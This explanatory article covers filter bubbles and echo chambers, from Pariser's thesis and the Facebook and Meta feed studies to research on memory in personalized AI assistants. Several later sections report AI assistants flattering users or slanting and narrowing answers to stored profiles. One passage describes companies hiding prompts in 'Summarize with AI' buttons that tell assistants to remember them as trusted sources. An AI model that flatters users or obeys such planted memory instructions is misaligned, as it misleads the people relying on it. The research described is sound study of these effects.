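# Filter bubbles and echo chambers, from social media feeds to personalized AI assistants

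## Pariser's thesis and how AI assistants are personalized

A filter bubble is the information an algorithm selects for a person based on their past behaviour, which may leave out what would challenge them. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the American activist Eli Pariser gave this name to what he saw in Google's search results and Facebook's news feed. He feared that such filtering would cause what researchers call polarization, in which people's opinions, or their feelings about opponents, move further apart. Others, including Facebook's own researchers, have disputed how much algorithms contribute to this. People now have the same fear about AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which can store information about a user and use it in later answers.

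### The Daily Me

In 1994 Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the Media Lab at MIT, was looking for a way to cope with hundreds of television channels. He proposed a software agent that would follow every newspaper, newswire and broadcast and write a summary for its owner alone. He called it the Daily Me. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought this was a terrible idea. In Pariser's account, Lanier warned that an agent would work from a cartoon of its owner's interests, and that it would probably end up serving advertisers too, because advertising paid for online commerce.

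*Democracy and the Internet*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001), treats the Daily Me as a political problem. Most of the services Sunstein had in mind asked people what they wanted. The website Zatso, for example, let visitors pick the subjects of their own newscast. Another of his examples, the television recorder TiVo, already inferred people's tastes from what they watched. Sunstein granted that such services made life more convenient, but he objected that perfect choice takes away two things democracy needs. People have to come across topics and opinions they would never have picked, including irritating ones, and they need some shared experiences, or they will struggle to solve problems together. A city newspaper supplied both almost by accident, as a busy street does.

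Sunstein expected that many people, given the choice, would seek out information that agrees with what they already think, a tendency social scientists call selective exposure. He also described how this could change opinions. After like-minded people discuss a question, they tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they started with. Sunstein gave two reasons: they hear arguments mostly from one side, and each person shifts a little to stay in good standing with the rest. The first reason applies well enough to someone reading a personalized page alone, but the second applies poorly because it depends on being in a group.

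### What Pariser added

Sunstein wrote about citizens who do their own filtering, while Pariser wrote about software that does it for them. Pariser dated the change to 4 December 2009, when Google extended personalized search from people with accounts to everybody. The journalist Danny Sullivan explained the mechanism that day in Search Engine Land's *Google Now Personalizes Everyone's Search Results*. Google recorded which results people clicked on in each browser and kept the record for 180 days. Sites that a person often clicked on, such as Amazon or Barnes & Noble, would rank higher in that person's later results. The boost could move a borderline site onto the first page, but it would not bring up Amazon for someone looking for a plumber.

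In the spring of 2010, while oil from BP's Deepwater Horizon well was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One got a first page with links about the spill, while the other got investment information and nothing about the spill except an advertisement by BP. The number of results also differed, with about 180 million for one and 139 million for the other. Both friends were educated, left-leaning women from the American Northeast, and Pariser asked readers to imagine how much more the results would differ for an elderly Republican in Texas.

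That last step is weak because two searches are not enough to establish why the pages differed, and politics is an unlikely explanation since the women had similar politics. Pariser's Facebook story is more directly about belief. He had deliberately befriended conservatives, then noticed that their links had stopped appearing in his feed. He concluded that Facebook had registered that he clicked more often on his progressive friends' links.

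Pariser argued that personalized filters are worse than partisan news because they take away the reader's ability to allow for a slant. Someone who turns on Fox News has chosen a filter and can allow for its slant. A personalized page is selected by software, using criteria the reader never set. The filter is also invisible. Google did not tell people who it took them to be, so they could easily mistake a tailored page for a neutral one. Each reader is alone in the result, whereas even the viewers of a golf channel share a frame of reference. People also don't choose to enter a filter bubble. Companies install these filters because relevant content helps them sell advertising, so Pariser expected them to become harder and harder to avoid.

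The process is also self-reinforcing. Past clicks determine what appears, and people can click only on what appears, so a profile becomes more fixed with use. Pariser called this the "you-loop". In his 2011 TED talk, *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, he added that clicks are a poor guide even to what people want for themselves. Netflix customers, for example, queued up serious films but kept watching light ones. A filter based on clicks therefore reflects people's impulses but not their aspirations. On this view, personalization hides topics such as homelessness and prison populations as well as opposing opinions, because few people enjoy clicking on them. A bubble need not be partisan at all and could consist entirely of celebrity gossip.

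Google rejected this picture in *Some thoughts on personalization* (2011), in which the engineer Amit Singhal wrote that personalization was never meant to turn results into a mirror of the searcher. He said the company could not be confident that a given person preferred the *New York Times* to the *Wall Street Journal*, and that it ran algorithms specifically to promote variety. In 2009, Sullivan had asked Google about partisan results. The company denied that conservatives would end up seeing only conservative sites, but it would not tell him what share of searches it personalized. His report also complicates the charge that personalization was invisible, since Google put a "View customizations" link on pages it had altered and let people opt out, although the link no longer showed which earlier searches had caused the change.

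### Four claims in one thesis

Pariser's argument runs together four claims that researchers can test separately:

1. Algorithms show different people different things. Comparing what two people get for the same search tests this.
2. The differences follow people's beliefs. Results that vary with location or shopping habits do not count; results that vary with politics do.
3. The selection narrows what people see. One way to test this is to measure cross-cutting content, meaning news or opinion associated with the political side opposed to the reader's, with the algorithm and without it.
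4. The narrowing changes what people believe. Here a study has to measure opinions, and a record of what appeared on the screen is not enough.

Each claim can be true even if the next is false. The BP searches support only the claim about difference. The claim about narrowing is harder to assess because it needs a baseline. A feed could well be narrower than a newspaper's front page but wider than what the same reader would choose unaided. The claim about belief could also fail, since a person might read one-sided pages for years without changing their opinions if those opinions come from family or work.

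### Bubbles and echo chambers

In ordinary usage, an echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly hear views like their own, whether because of an algorithm, their friends or their own choices. A filter bubble can produce one, but echo chambers also form offline. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) that this usage hides an important difference between not hearing other voices and distrusting them.

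Nguyen calls the first condition an epistemic bubble, in which relevant voices are missing but nobody has discredited them. Technology creates one kind, the filter bubble, and people create another when they get their news from friends they chose because they enjoy their company. He imagines someone whose whole network consists of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. This person would hear everything about new opera but might miss the country's slide into fascism.

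Nguyen uses the term "echo chamber" only for the second condition, a stricter sense than the ordinary one. Members of such a group may hear outsiders but dismiss what they say, because the beliefs that unite the group include reasons to distrust anyone outside it. His main example, taken from the communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, is the radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose attacks on the mainstream media gave listeners reasons to discount their reporting.

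Giving people the information they lack can burst a filter bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, where members already expect outsiders to lie. Pariser's remedy, algorithms that also show people uncomfortable and opposing material, therefore suits the filter bubbles he described but could backfire in echo chambers.

Agreement from others normally gives a person good reason to be more confident. Nguyen points out that it gives little reason when the person has selected the sources for agreeing, just as ten copies of one newspaper are no better evidence than one copy. This applies to any filter, and people inside a bubble tend to forget to discount the agreement they find there.

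### How assistant memory works

A personalized assistant is a chatbot whose answers depend on stored information about the user as well as on the question. Its language model, a program that writes text in response to text, carries nothing over by itself from one conversation to the next. Developers usually solve this with memory rather than by retraining the model. Memory consists of past conversations or notes about the user, which the assistant stores and adds to the text the model reads before it answers.

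Personalization starts with collecting information about the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, this can include saved facts, past chats, files, content from connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, in which users say how they want the assistant to respond. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory has come to depend less on explicit requests. The April 2024 version relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore. A year later OpenAI added a background process that goes through old chats and writes notes, and the 2026 version updates those notes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. Claude works a little differently. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it saves short notes, sorted by topic, during a chat and has a separate function that searches earlier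 conversations.

When a user asks a new question, the software picks out stored material that looks relevant and adds it to the context, the text the model reads before replying, together with the developer's general instructions and the question itself. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, note that some recent models can take in more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for a long history of conversations. The model itself does not change, and it can serve the next user with a different set of notes. A separate setting controls whether OpenAI may also train future models on a person's chats.

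Personalization can also affect web searches. OpenAI says that when the assistant searches the web, remembered details may shape the query. The profile can therefore affect which pages the model finds as well as how it interprets them.

Suppose two people ask an AI assistant whether their city should charge cars for entering the centre. The first has memory switched off, so the model receives only its general instructions and the question. Its reply explains the purpose of such charges, their likely effects on traffic, air quality and public revenue, and their costs to drivers and small firms. The second person has a stored profile: "Owns a delivery business with six vans. Thinks the city taxes too much. Likes short answers." The reply she gets opens with what the charge would cost six vans over a year, moves on to exemptions for business vehicles, and gives air quality one sentence at the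 end. Even if every statement in both replies is true, the van owner gets a different picture of the question, and she cannot easily tell whether the note about her vans or the one about taxes did more to shape it.

She does have more information than Pariser's friends had. ChatGPT users can read a summary of what the system has stored and may see a list of sources below an answer, though OpenAI cautions that either may be incomplete. Anthropic lets users open, edit and delete each topic in Claude's memory. It turns memory on by default for individual plans, so most of those users will not have actively chosen it, but it leaves out politics, religion and health unless the user asks to include them. Claude might therefore never save the line about taxes. Anthropic describes this exclusion only for memory, not for the separate function that searches past conversations.

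The van owner probably did want to know about her vans, but tailoring becomes a problem when it turns into sycophancy. Stored profiles can increase sycophancy, which Jain and colleagues divide into two forms. Agreement sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to approve of or flatter the user when that is not warranted, for example by calling the owner's feeble letter to the council compelling. Perspective sycophancy is the tendency to frame information from the user's own viewpoint, even without saying that the assistant agrees. The answer about the charge would be an example if the owner's opinion of taxes, rather than her business, had led the assistant to put air quality last. One reply can show both forms. For perspective sycophancy in particular, Jain and colleagues accept that the point at which mirroring becomes excessive is a value judgement, and no measurement settles it.

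Switching memory off for everybody would still leave a worry about narrowness, because most residents would then get something close to the first answer, with the same considerations in much the same order. This similarity in the answers that different users receive is called homogenization. It would restore some of the common experience whose loss Sunstein regretted, but it would also make a whole city depend on one account of the question.

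## What studies of Facebook and other platforms found

Pariser's best-known example came from Google, where an early measurement found only modest personalization. In 2013 researchers at Northeastern University reported that personalization changed 11.7% of search results on average, according to *Does Facebook drive political polarization?* from The Journalist's Resource. The same year another team analysed the browsing of more than 1.2 million people and found that they typically got their news directly from a few favourite sites. Search engines and social media could make people's reading more segregated but could also expose people to more opposing views.

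Neither team had access to records of what Facebook's news feed showed users. Only the company had those records, so its own staff did the first large study of the feed.

### Facebook's own study

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, studied 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics on their profiles. They tracked links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, for six months from July 2014. They scored each story by averaging the stated politics of the people who shared it. A story counted as cross-cutting for a liberal if mainly conservatives shared it, regardless of its content.

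If users had received stories from random strangers, about 45% of the hard news reaching liberals and 40% of the hard news reaching conservatives would have been cross-cutting. Among the stories their friends actually shared, the figures were 24% for liberals and 35% for conservatives.

Facebook's ranking then determined which of those stories appeared near the top of the feed. Liberals were 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story shared by friends than a like-minded one, and conservatives were 5% less likely. Clicking narrowed the selection by a further 6% for liberals and 17% for conservatives.

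These percentages compare two chances, so they can't be subtracted from the shares. Suppose a liberal's friends share 100 stories, of which 24 are cross-cutting and the other 76 are like-minded. If all 76 appear in the feed, about 22 of the 24 will too, which makes the feed 22.5% cross-cutting. The first two rows of the table come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from its ratios.

| Cross-cutting share of hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
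|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Seen after ranking (calculated) | about 22.5% | about 34% |
| Clicked on (calculated) | about 21.5% | about 30% |

Facebook's 2015 study concluded that individual choices limit exposure to challenging content more than algorithms do. This was true for conservatives, whose choices reduced exposure by 17% and whose feed ranking reduced it by 5%. For liberals, ranking had the larger effect, with reductions of 6% from choices and 8% from ranking. Ingram (2015), in *Facebook ‘filter bubble’ study raises more questions than it answers*, reported that the sociologist Nathan Jurgenson noticed this discrepancy at once.

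*Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), a company blog post by the same researchers, reports that cross-cutting stories made up 22% of the stories liberals saw and 20% of those they clicked, a bigger drop at the clicking stage than the ratios imply. Rounding may explain some of the difference. People also click less on links further down the feed. The click ratio adjusts for this effect, but the raw clicks still include it, so some of what looks like choice may be due to the ranking.

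Friends mattered more than either for liberals, whose cross-cutting share fell by 21 percentage points between the first two rows. For conservatives, it fell by only five points, not much more than the drop of about four points from clicking.

For sceptics, the important result was how much opposing news people still saw. Cross-cutting stories made up more than a fifth of the hard news that liberals saw and about a third of what conservatives saw. Among people whose friends had shared at least one story from each side, 96% saw at least one cross-cutting story, though only 54% clicked on one. The Stanford researcher Sharad Goel accepted that people seem to be surrounded by like-minded opinion, but told Science News, in *On Facebook, you control the slant of the news you choose*, that Facebook's algorithms were not to blame.

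### Objections, and Pariser's reply

Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan thought the study read like an attempt to excuse Facebook. In the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), he pointed out that only 9% of Facebook users put their politics on their profiles, and that the researchers could interpret fewer than half of those entries. The sample therefore represented only about 4% of users, who were not typical. The researchers answered in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that the sample covered 25% of active American adults. That percentage implies a base of about 40 million people, far fewer than everyone with an account. But the researchers agreed that their figures did not describe the whole public, and suggested that people who state their politics are probably more interested in politics than other users.

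It is hard to know which way this skewed the results. Political enthusiasts may read more from their opponents, even if only to argue with them. But in a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that people with weaker affiliations had more cross-cutting content at every stage, so a broader sample might have looked less segregated.

Sandvig also objected to comparing ranking with clicks, because the two influence each other, as in Pariser's "you-loop". He wrote that asking which matters more is like comparing the dangers of smoking and coal mining in a study of coal miners who smoke. Facebook also suggests friends, so even the second row of the table may partly reflect an algorithm. Messing later conceded in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that his claim about individual choice had ignored the possible influence of friend recommendations.

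This objection undermines the division of blame more than it undermines the measurement. Given the friends people had, ranking removed only a little cross-cutting news, but it remained unknown how much Facebook's algorithms as a whole had narrowed people's reading over the years.

In his 2015 reply, Pariser conceded that the effect was smaller than expected, as Messing recalls, but objected that nobody outside Facebook could reproduce the study. The researchers published their code and summary data, which let others check the calculations, but collecting the data again would still have required Facebook's cooperation.

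Pariser later revised part of his theory. In The Markup's *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021), he said he had paid too much attention to content and too little to relationships. He had once assumed that a liberal who saw more of Fox News would grow more sympathetic to conservatives. He now thought that liberal would mostly see the network's most inflammatory material and think less of its viewers. He still held platforms responsible, because their recommendations help determine which communities people join.

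Some researchers worried that the attacks on the 2015 study would backfire. Gateway Journalism Review's *Facebook v. Science* reported that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan urged critics not to attack Facebook every time it published research, because it might stop publishing. Eight years later, he was the first author of one of the experiments that followed.

### The 2020 election experiments

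The 2015 study measured what people saw but did not test whether it changed their opinions. To test that, researchers needed to alter some people's feeds at random and compare those people with everyone else. Meta, Facebook's parent company, let a group of outside academics do this around the 2020 US election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

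In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a feed with the newest posts first for three months, while a control group kept the usual algorithm. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023).

The chronological feed did not show Facebook users a larger share of posts from the other side, as it should have if the algorithm had been hiding them. The share of these cross-cutting posts fell slightly, from 20.7% to 18.7%. Iyer reports that the like-minded share also fell, from 53.7% to 48.1%. Under either system, people saw about 39 cross-cutting posts for every 100 like-minded ones. The algorithm had mainly reduced the share of posts that were neither, which came from moderate friends and sources with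 mixed audiences. Without it, their share rose from about 26% of the feed to 33%.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, while on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in how extreme people's views on issues were, how much they disliked the other party, or how much they knew about politics.

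A second experiment kept the algorithm but had it show less like-minded content. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. For a random half, they lowered the ranking of everything from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Like-minded content averaged 36.2% of these users' feeds, compared with 53.7% in the control group. On a typical day, they saw 92 like-minded posts instead of 143.

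Opposing content filled less than half of the gap left by like-minded posts. Its share was 27.9% in the treated group and 20.7% in the control group, while posts from sources in neither camp increased more. People in the treated group were also more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw. Their attitudes did not detectably change on any of eight measures, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. The team could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary).

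This is strong evidence against the idea that reducing like-minded content for a few months will moderate people's political views, but weaker evidence that such content never affected them. Nyhan and colleagues noted that they could not measure the effects of people's previous years on Facebook. For ethical reasons, they had only reduced like-minded content, and increasing it might have a larger effect. Political posts and news also each made up only about 7% of the typical user's feed, so even a large change to the feed altered little of the political information that person received.

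A null result also does not rule out small effects that build up. Messing cites the researchers Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham, who argued that the experiments' data were too noisy for such effects to be detected.

A third team, led by Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, followed links to political news among 208 million American users from September 2020 to February 2021, without changing anyone's feed or measuring attitudes. For each link, they compared the people who could have seen it with those who saw it and those who clicked or reacted. Their segregation index runs from 0, when liberals and conservatives see the same sources, to 1, when their sources do not overlap. Among people who saw the news, the index was around 0.35 when the team compared whole websites. It rose at each step from potential audience to engagement, and they concluded that algorithms and users both added to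 segregation.

Messing disputed the algorithm's part in this. He preferred to count individual links rather than websites, because a site like YouTube carries videos from the far left and the far right and so looks mixed even if each video has a one-sided audience. When the team counted links, segregation was much higher, but ranking made no difference to it on average. González-Bailón pointed him to a more detailed breakdown, in which ranking slightly increased segregation for links that individual users and Pages posted and reduced it for links in groups. Messing had a stake in the argument, having worked at Facebook and co-written the 2015 study. But the team had also warned that counting by website understates segregation, so his preference for links seems reasonable.

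### The emergency changes

Meta changed its algorithm during the experiments, making 63 emergency changes after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this altered the algorithmic feed that Guess and colleagues had compared with the chronological one.

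Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the emergency changes. They argued that the changes could explain a considerable part of the reported difference, and that readers might wrongly credit Facebook's ordinary algorithm for it. They acknowledged that the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and that the periods did not match exactly.

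The original authors replied that their results applied only to the algorithm in use at the time and that their overall conclusions stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Wagner recalled that Facebook had announced them publicly, but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

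The criticism most weakens the finding about misinformation. It probably matters less for the balance between political sides, because the share of content from like-minded sources in Nyhan's control group stayed at about 54% while Meta was making the changes. The effect on attitudes is harder to judge, because switching off the algorithm might have made more difference if the algorithm had been less restrained.

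### Experiments on X

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found effects on opinion that the Meta studies did not. Germain Gauthier, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 active American users in 2023 without the company's involvement. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that the algorithmic feed moved users' political views to the right, and that the effect persisted after they returned to a chronological feed.

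That persistence suggests another explanation for the Meta results. Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off for people who were already used to it. According to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, the X researchers suspected that first exposure to an algorithm permanently changes how people use a platform. For example, someone might follow accounts that the algorithm recommends and keep seeing their posts after switching to a chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off would then have little effect, even if switching it on had a large one.

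The X result supports Pariser's fourth claim, that what people see in a feed changes what they believe, better than it supports the filter bubble as a whole. If a feed only reinforced each reader's politics, liberals should move left and conservatives right. The overall shift to the right looks more like the influence of a slanted newspaper, except that users may not recognize the feed's slant.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of hostility with a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they scrolled, so the researchers did not need the company's permission. Moving posts hostile to political opponents up or down changed how people felt about the other party. Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, considers this some of the clearest causal evidence that feed algorithms shape polarization. The result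 fits Pariser's later worry about inflammatory content, since a feed can show people plenty of the other side and still make them dislike it more.

### Why the findings differ

A systematic review by Hartmann and colleagues (2025) links the disagreement over echo chambers to differences in definition and method. The Facebook figures show how much the definition can matter. In 2020, about half of American users were in an echo chamber if the term means getting more than 50% of one's feed from like-minded sources, but a fifth were if it means getting more than 75%.

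Studies also use different baselines. Bakshy and colleagues compared the Facebook feed with everything a person's friends had shared and found that ranking removed some opposing news. Guess and colleagues compared it with a feed that showed the newest posts first and found slightly more cross-cutting content under the algorithm. These results do not contradict each other, because the baselines differ. Facebook also changed its ranking between the two studies, and Bakshy's team counted only hard news, while Guess's team counted all posts.

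Randomized experiments are also limited in what they can show about a whole society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that they suit outcomes that each person experiences separately, whereas societal polarization emerges from people's interactions. For example, participants in the chronological-feed experiment had friends who still used algorithmic feeds, which could influence what those friends posted. If the algorithm also led politicians to write angrier posts, both groups would have seen those posts, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the effect. Observational studies can follow such changes across a whole platform, but it is hard to separate the algorithm's influence from everything else that happened at the same time.

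## The case that personalized assistants reinforce beliefs

A feed ranks what other people have posted, but an assistant writes its answer for the person who asked. Those who fear a new kind of filter bubble think this makes assistants more dangerous than feeds. Their argument has four steps. First, people ask questions that lean towards what they already believe. Second, the assistant infers who they are from their wording or from stored notes. Third, its answers lean the same way. Fourth, after enough such answers, people hold their beliefs more firmly. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and the evidence is weakest for the last one.

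### Slanted questions

The main experiment on how people question chatbots is already dated because it used a 2023 GPT-4 model without memory. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research one of three disputes and write a short essay. The disputes were about universal health care, student debt, and federal money for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. Some participants used a search engine and others a chatbot, but both systems drew on the same 47 documents, split almost evenly between the two sides.

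For each person, the researchers subtracted the share of questions that went against their existing view from the share that favoured it. The average difference was 1.5% for people using the search engine and 15–16% for people using the chatbot, whether or not it cited sources. Since people asked three or four questions each, that is about one extra slanted question for every two chatbot users. People wrote to the chatbot in fuller sentences, which left more room for opinion. One participant told it that American colleges were overpriced and greedy, and asked whether that wasn't the real issue.

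These questions had little effect on what people concluded. Chatbot users' attitudes moved no further than search users', and their essays were no more one-sided. The groups did react differently to two new articles, one from each side. On a five-point scale, search users agreed with the like-minded article 0.8 points more than with the opposing one, while for chatbot users the gap was 1.8 to 1.9 points. The larger gap is some sign that chatbot users' views hardened, but a change in their stated attitudes would have been stronger evidence.

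Comparing only the questions also misses the filtering that search users do when they choose which articles to open. They asked balanced questions but opened an average of 4.5 like-minded articles and 3.3 opposing ones. A chatbot that combines both sides in one answer removes that choice, so some of the selective exposure may have moved from choosing articles to choosing what to ask.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 more people chatbots deliberately slanted towards or against their views, and compared their results with those of the 75 people who had used the neutral chatbot. The excess of belief-confirming questions was 43% with the agreeing chatbot, 16% with the neutral one and 12% with the opposing one. People who used the agreeing chatbot also moved 0.27 points further in the direction they already leaned, on a six-point scale. Those who used the neutral chatbot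 did not move on average, but the difference between these two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

This looks like Pariser's "you-loop", with agreeable answers encouraging more slanted questions. Users of the opposing chatbot noticed its bias, but users of the agreeing chatbot rated it as hardly more biased towards them than users of the neutral chatbot rated theirs. However, the researchers built in the slant themselves, using each person's answers to a questionnaire, whereas a real assistant would have to find out what the user believes and then act on it.

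### What the assistant knows

Assistants collect a lot about their users without being asked. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 notes saved by ChatGPT, taken from records that 80 users obtained under European data protection law and donated. They found no user request to save anything for 96% of the notes. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 95.4% of 7,051 memory updates.

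About half the notes (52%) contained psychological information, such as a user's fears, goals or beliefs, and 84% stayed close to what the user had said. Explicit notes about politics must have been rare, because only 7% of the notes contained data that European law specially protects, which includes political opinions, and most of those concerned health.

An assistant may be able to guess a person's politics from ordinary conversations. Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, making about 90 queries each. Two models then described each student's politics from these conversations. Students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description as broadly accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. These results are less impressive given that 17 of the 38 students called themselves liberal or very liberal, so a model could often have been right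 by assuming that a student was liberal.

Outsiders can also tamper with what an assistant remembers. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports that Microsoft researchers found 31 companies had hidden more than 50 prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first.

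### Answers that agree with the user

To test whether stored information makes models more agreeable, Jain and colleagues adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the person did behave badly. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done something wrong. They could not use companies' own memory features, so they had a model condense each student's conversations into a profile. The table shows how often answers were sycophantic without context, and the change in percentage points when the model also received a student's full conversations or the profile.

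| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The increases for the first three models are large, but the models probably were not responding to the individual students. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, mattered more than the facts about the user. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. Even unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student raised agreement by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An assistant that tells everybody they are right is a problem, but it does not create a filter bubble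 in Pariser's sense, because it does not select anything to suit the individual.

The test of perspective sycophancy comes closer to a filter bubble. Students read short explanations of policies on ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, and rated how well each matched their own politics on a four-point scale. Giving the model a student's conversations made no significant difference on average. The match improved only when the model could guess the student's politics. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the guess was very accurate than when the model had no idea. The same students judged both the guesses and the explanations, so part of this difference may come from students who rate everything generously. The test covered only two models and did not use memory profiles, so the large increases in the table do not apply to political explanations.

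Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used ChatGPT's own memory. They set up one account with Republican opinions and one with Democratic opinions on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes. ChatGPT saved nothing when the researchers just repeated the opinions, up to ten times, and began saving them only when they discussed their reasons. They then started new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. The Republican account's answers referred more to the economy and local matters, while the Democratic account's referred more to democracy and global matters. The study is small and no real users took part, but it suggests that remembered opinions can affect answers on subjects the user has never discussed.

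OpenAI intends its assistant to reflect users' views to some extent. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the product should take a middle position by default but users should be able to move it far from that position. If someone wants it to be conservative, he said, "it should reflect you", according to CJR.

### When agreement is a mistake

Agreement is often the right response, such as when a user correctly says that the Earth is warming, so a study that counts every agreement as sycophancy will exaggerate the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore first judged whether each user's claim was valid, contested, false or impossible to check in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They counted a failure only when a model did not challenge a claim that called for correction. Jain and colleagues had addressed the same problem by choosing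 stories in which a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, but a forum's judgment of someone's manners is a rougher standard.

The Meta team wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree, each suited to one of 953 invented users. When they put a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the match between profile and user did seem to matter here, unlike in the Reddit stories.

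Past conversations had a smaller effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when they came from a different invented user. Length alone was not the cause, because a long stretch of maths, science and coding questions lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points. Personal conversation of any kind may make a model more likely to agree with the user.

The message itself often mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% of the time when the user seemed open to it. The way a person asks can therefore produce a slanted answer even from an assistant that has no memory of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed their messages to elicit inappropriate agreement, so everyday rates may be much lower.

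### Answers that leave things out

An assistant can also narrow what people see without endorsing any opinion. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 preferences that real people had expressed to chatbots. They paired each with an open question on a related subject, where the preference might influence the answer but did not have to. They asked a model each question ten times and grouped answers that would serve the person asking in much the same way.

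They measured variety by entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of the ten answers that falls into each group. *H* is 0 when all ten answers fall into one group and 1 when they split evenly between two. GPT-6 Sol scored 1.46 without memory and between 0.67 and 1.02 with five different memory systems. Across six models, memory reduced entropy by about 34% on average. With memory, about a third of the questions got effectively the same answer all ten times, compared with 6% without it.

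Yet variety hardly changed when the models received the person's entire conversation history, which contained the same preference. In the full history, the preference sat among as many as 30,000 tokens of other conversation, whereas a memory system extracts it and presents it to the model. The Meta study fits this explanation, because the effect of a profile fell from 7 points to 3.9 when a long run of maths and science separated it from the user's message. Jain and colleagues' results also fit for three of their five models, which agreed much more when given a profile than when given the conversations behind it. A few notes about a person seem to slant answers more than a full record of what they said, and commercial memory features largely work by condensing conversations into such notes.

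Less variety can be an improvement, as when an assistant stops suggesting steak to a vegetarian. To account for this, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, pooled the answers that models gave to 50 invented users and marked which would be useful to each one. They then checked whether personalized answers omitted options that the user would have wanted. Across 13 models, adding profiles and retrieved memories made this narrowing 41.7% worse on average.

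One problem is that models use stored preferences where they don't belong. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan et al., 2026) gives the example of a person who likes music with a strong beat, asks for something to fall asleep to, and gets fast tracks. People recognized an irrelevant preference 86% of the time, but the four models did so only 6% to 38% of the time, even when reminded to check. The researchers call one resulting error a "filter bubble", in which an assistant offers only what fits the preference although general suggestions would also suit.

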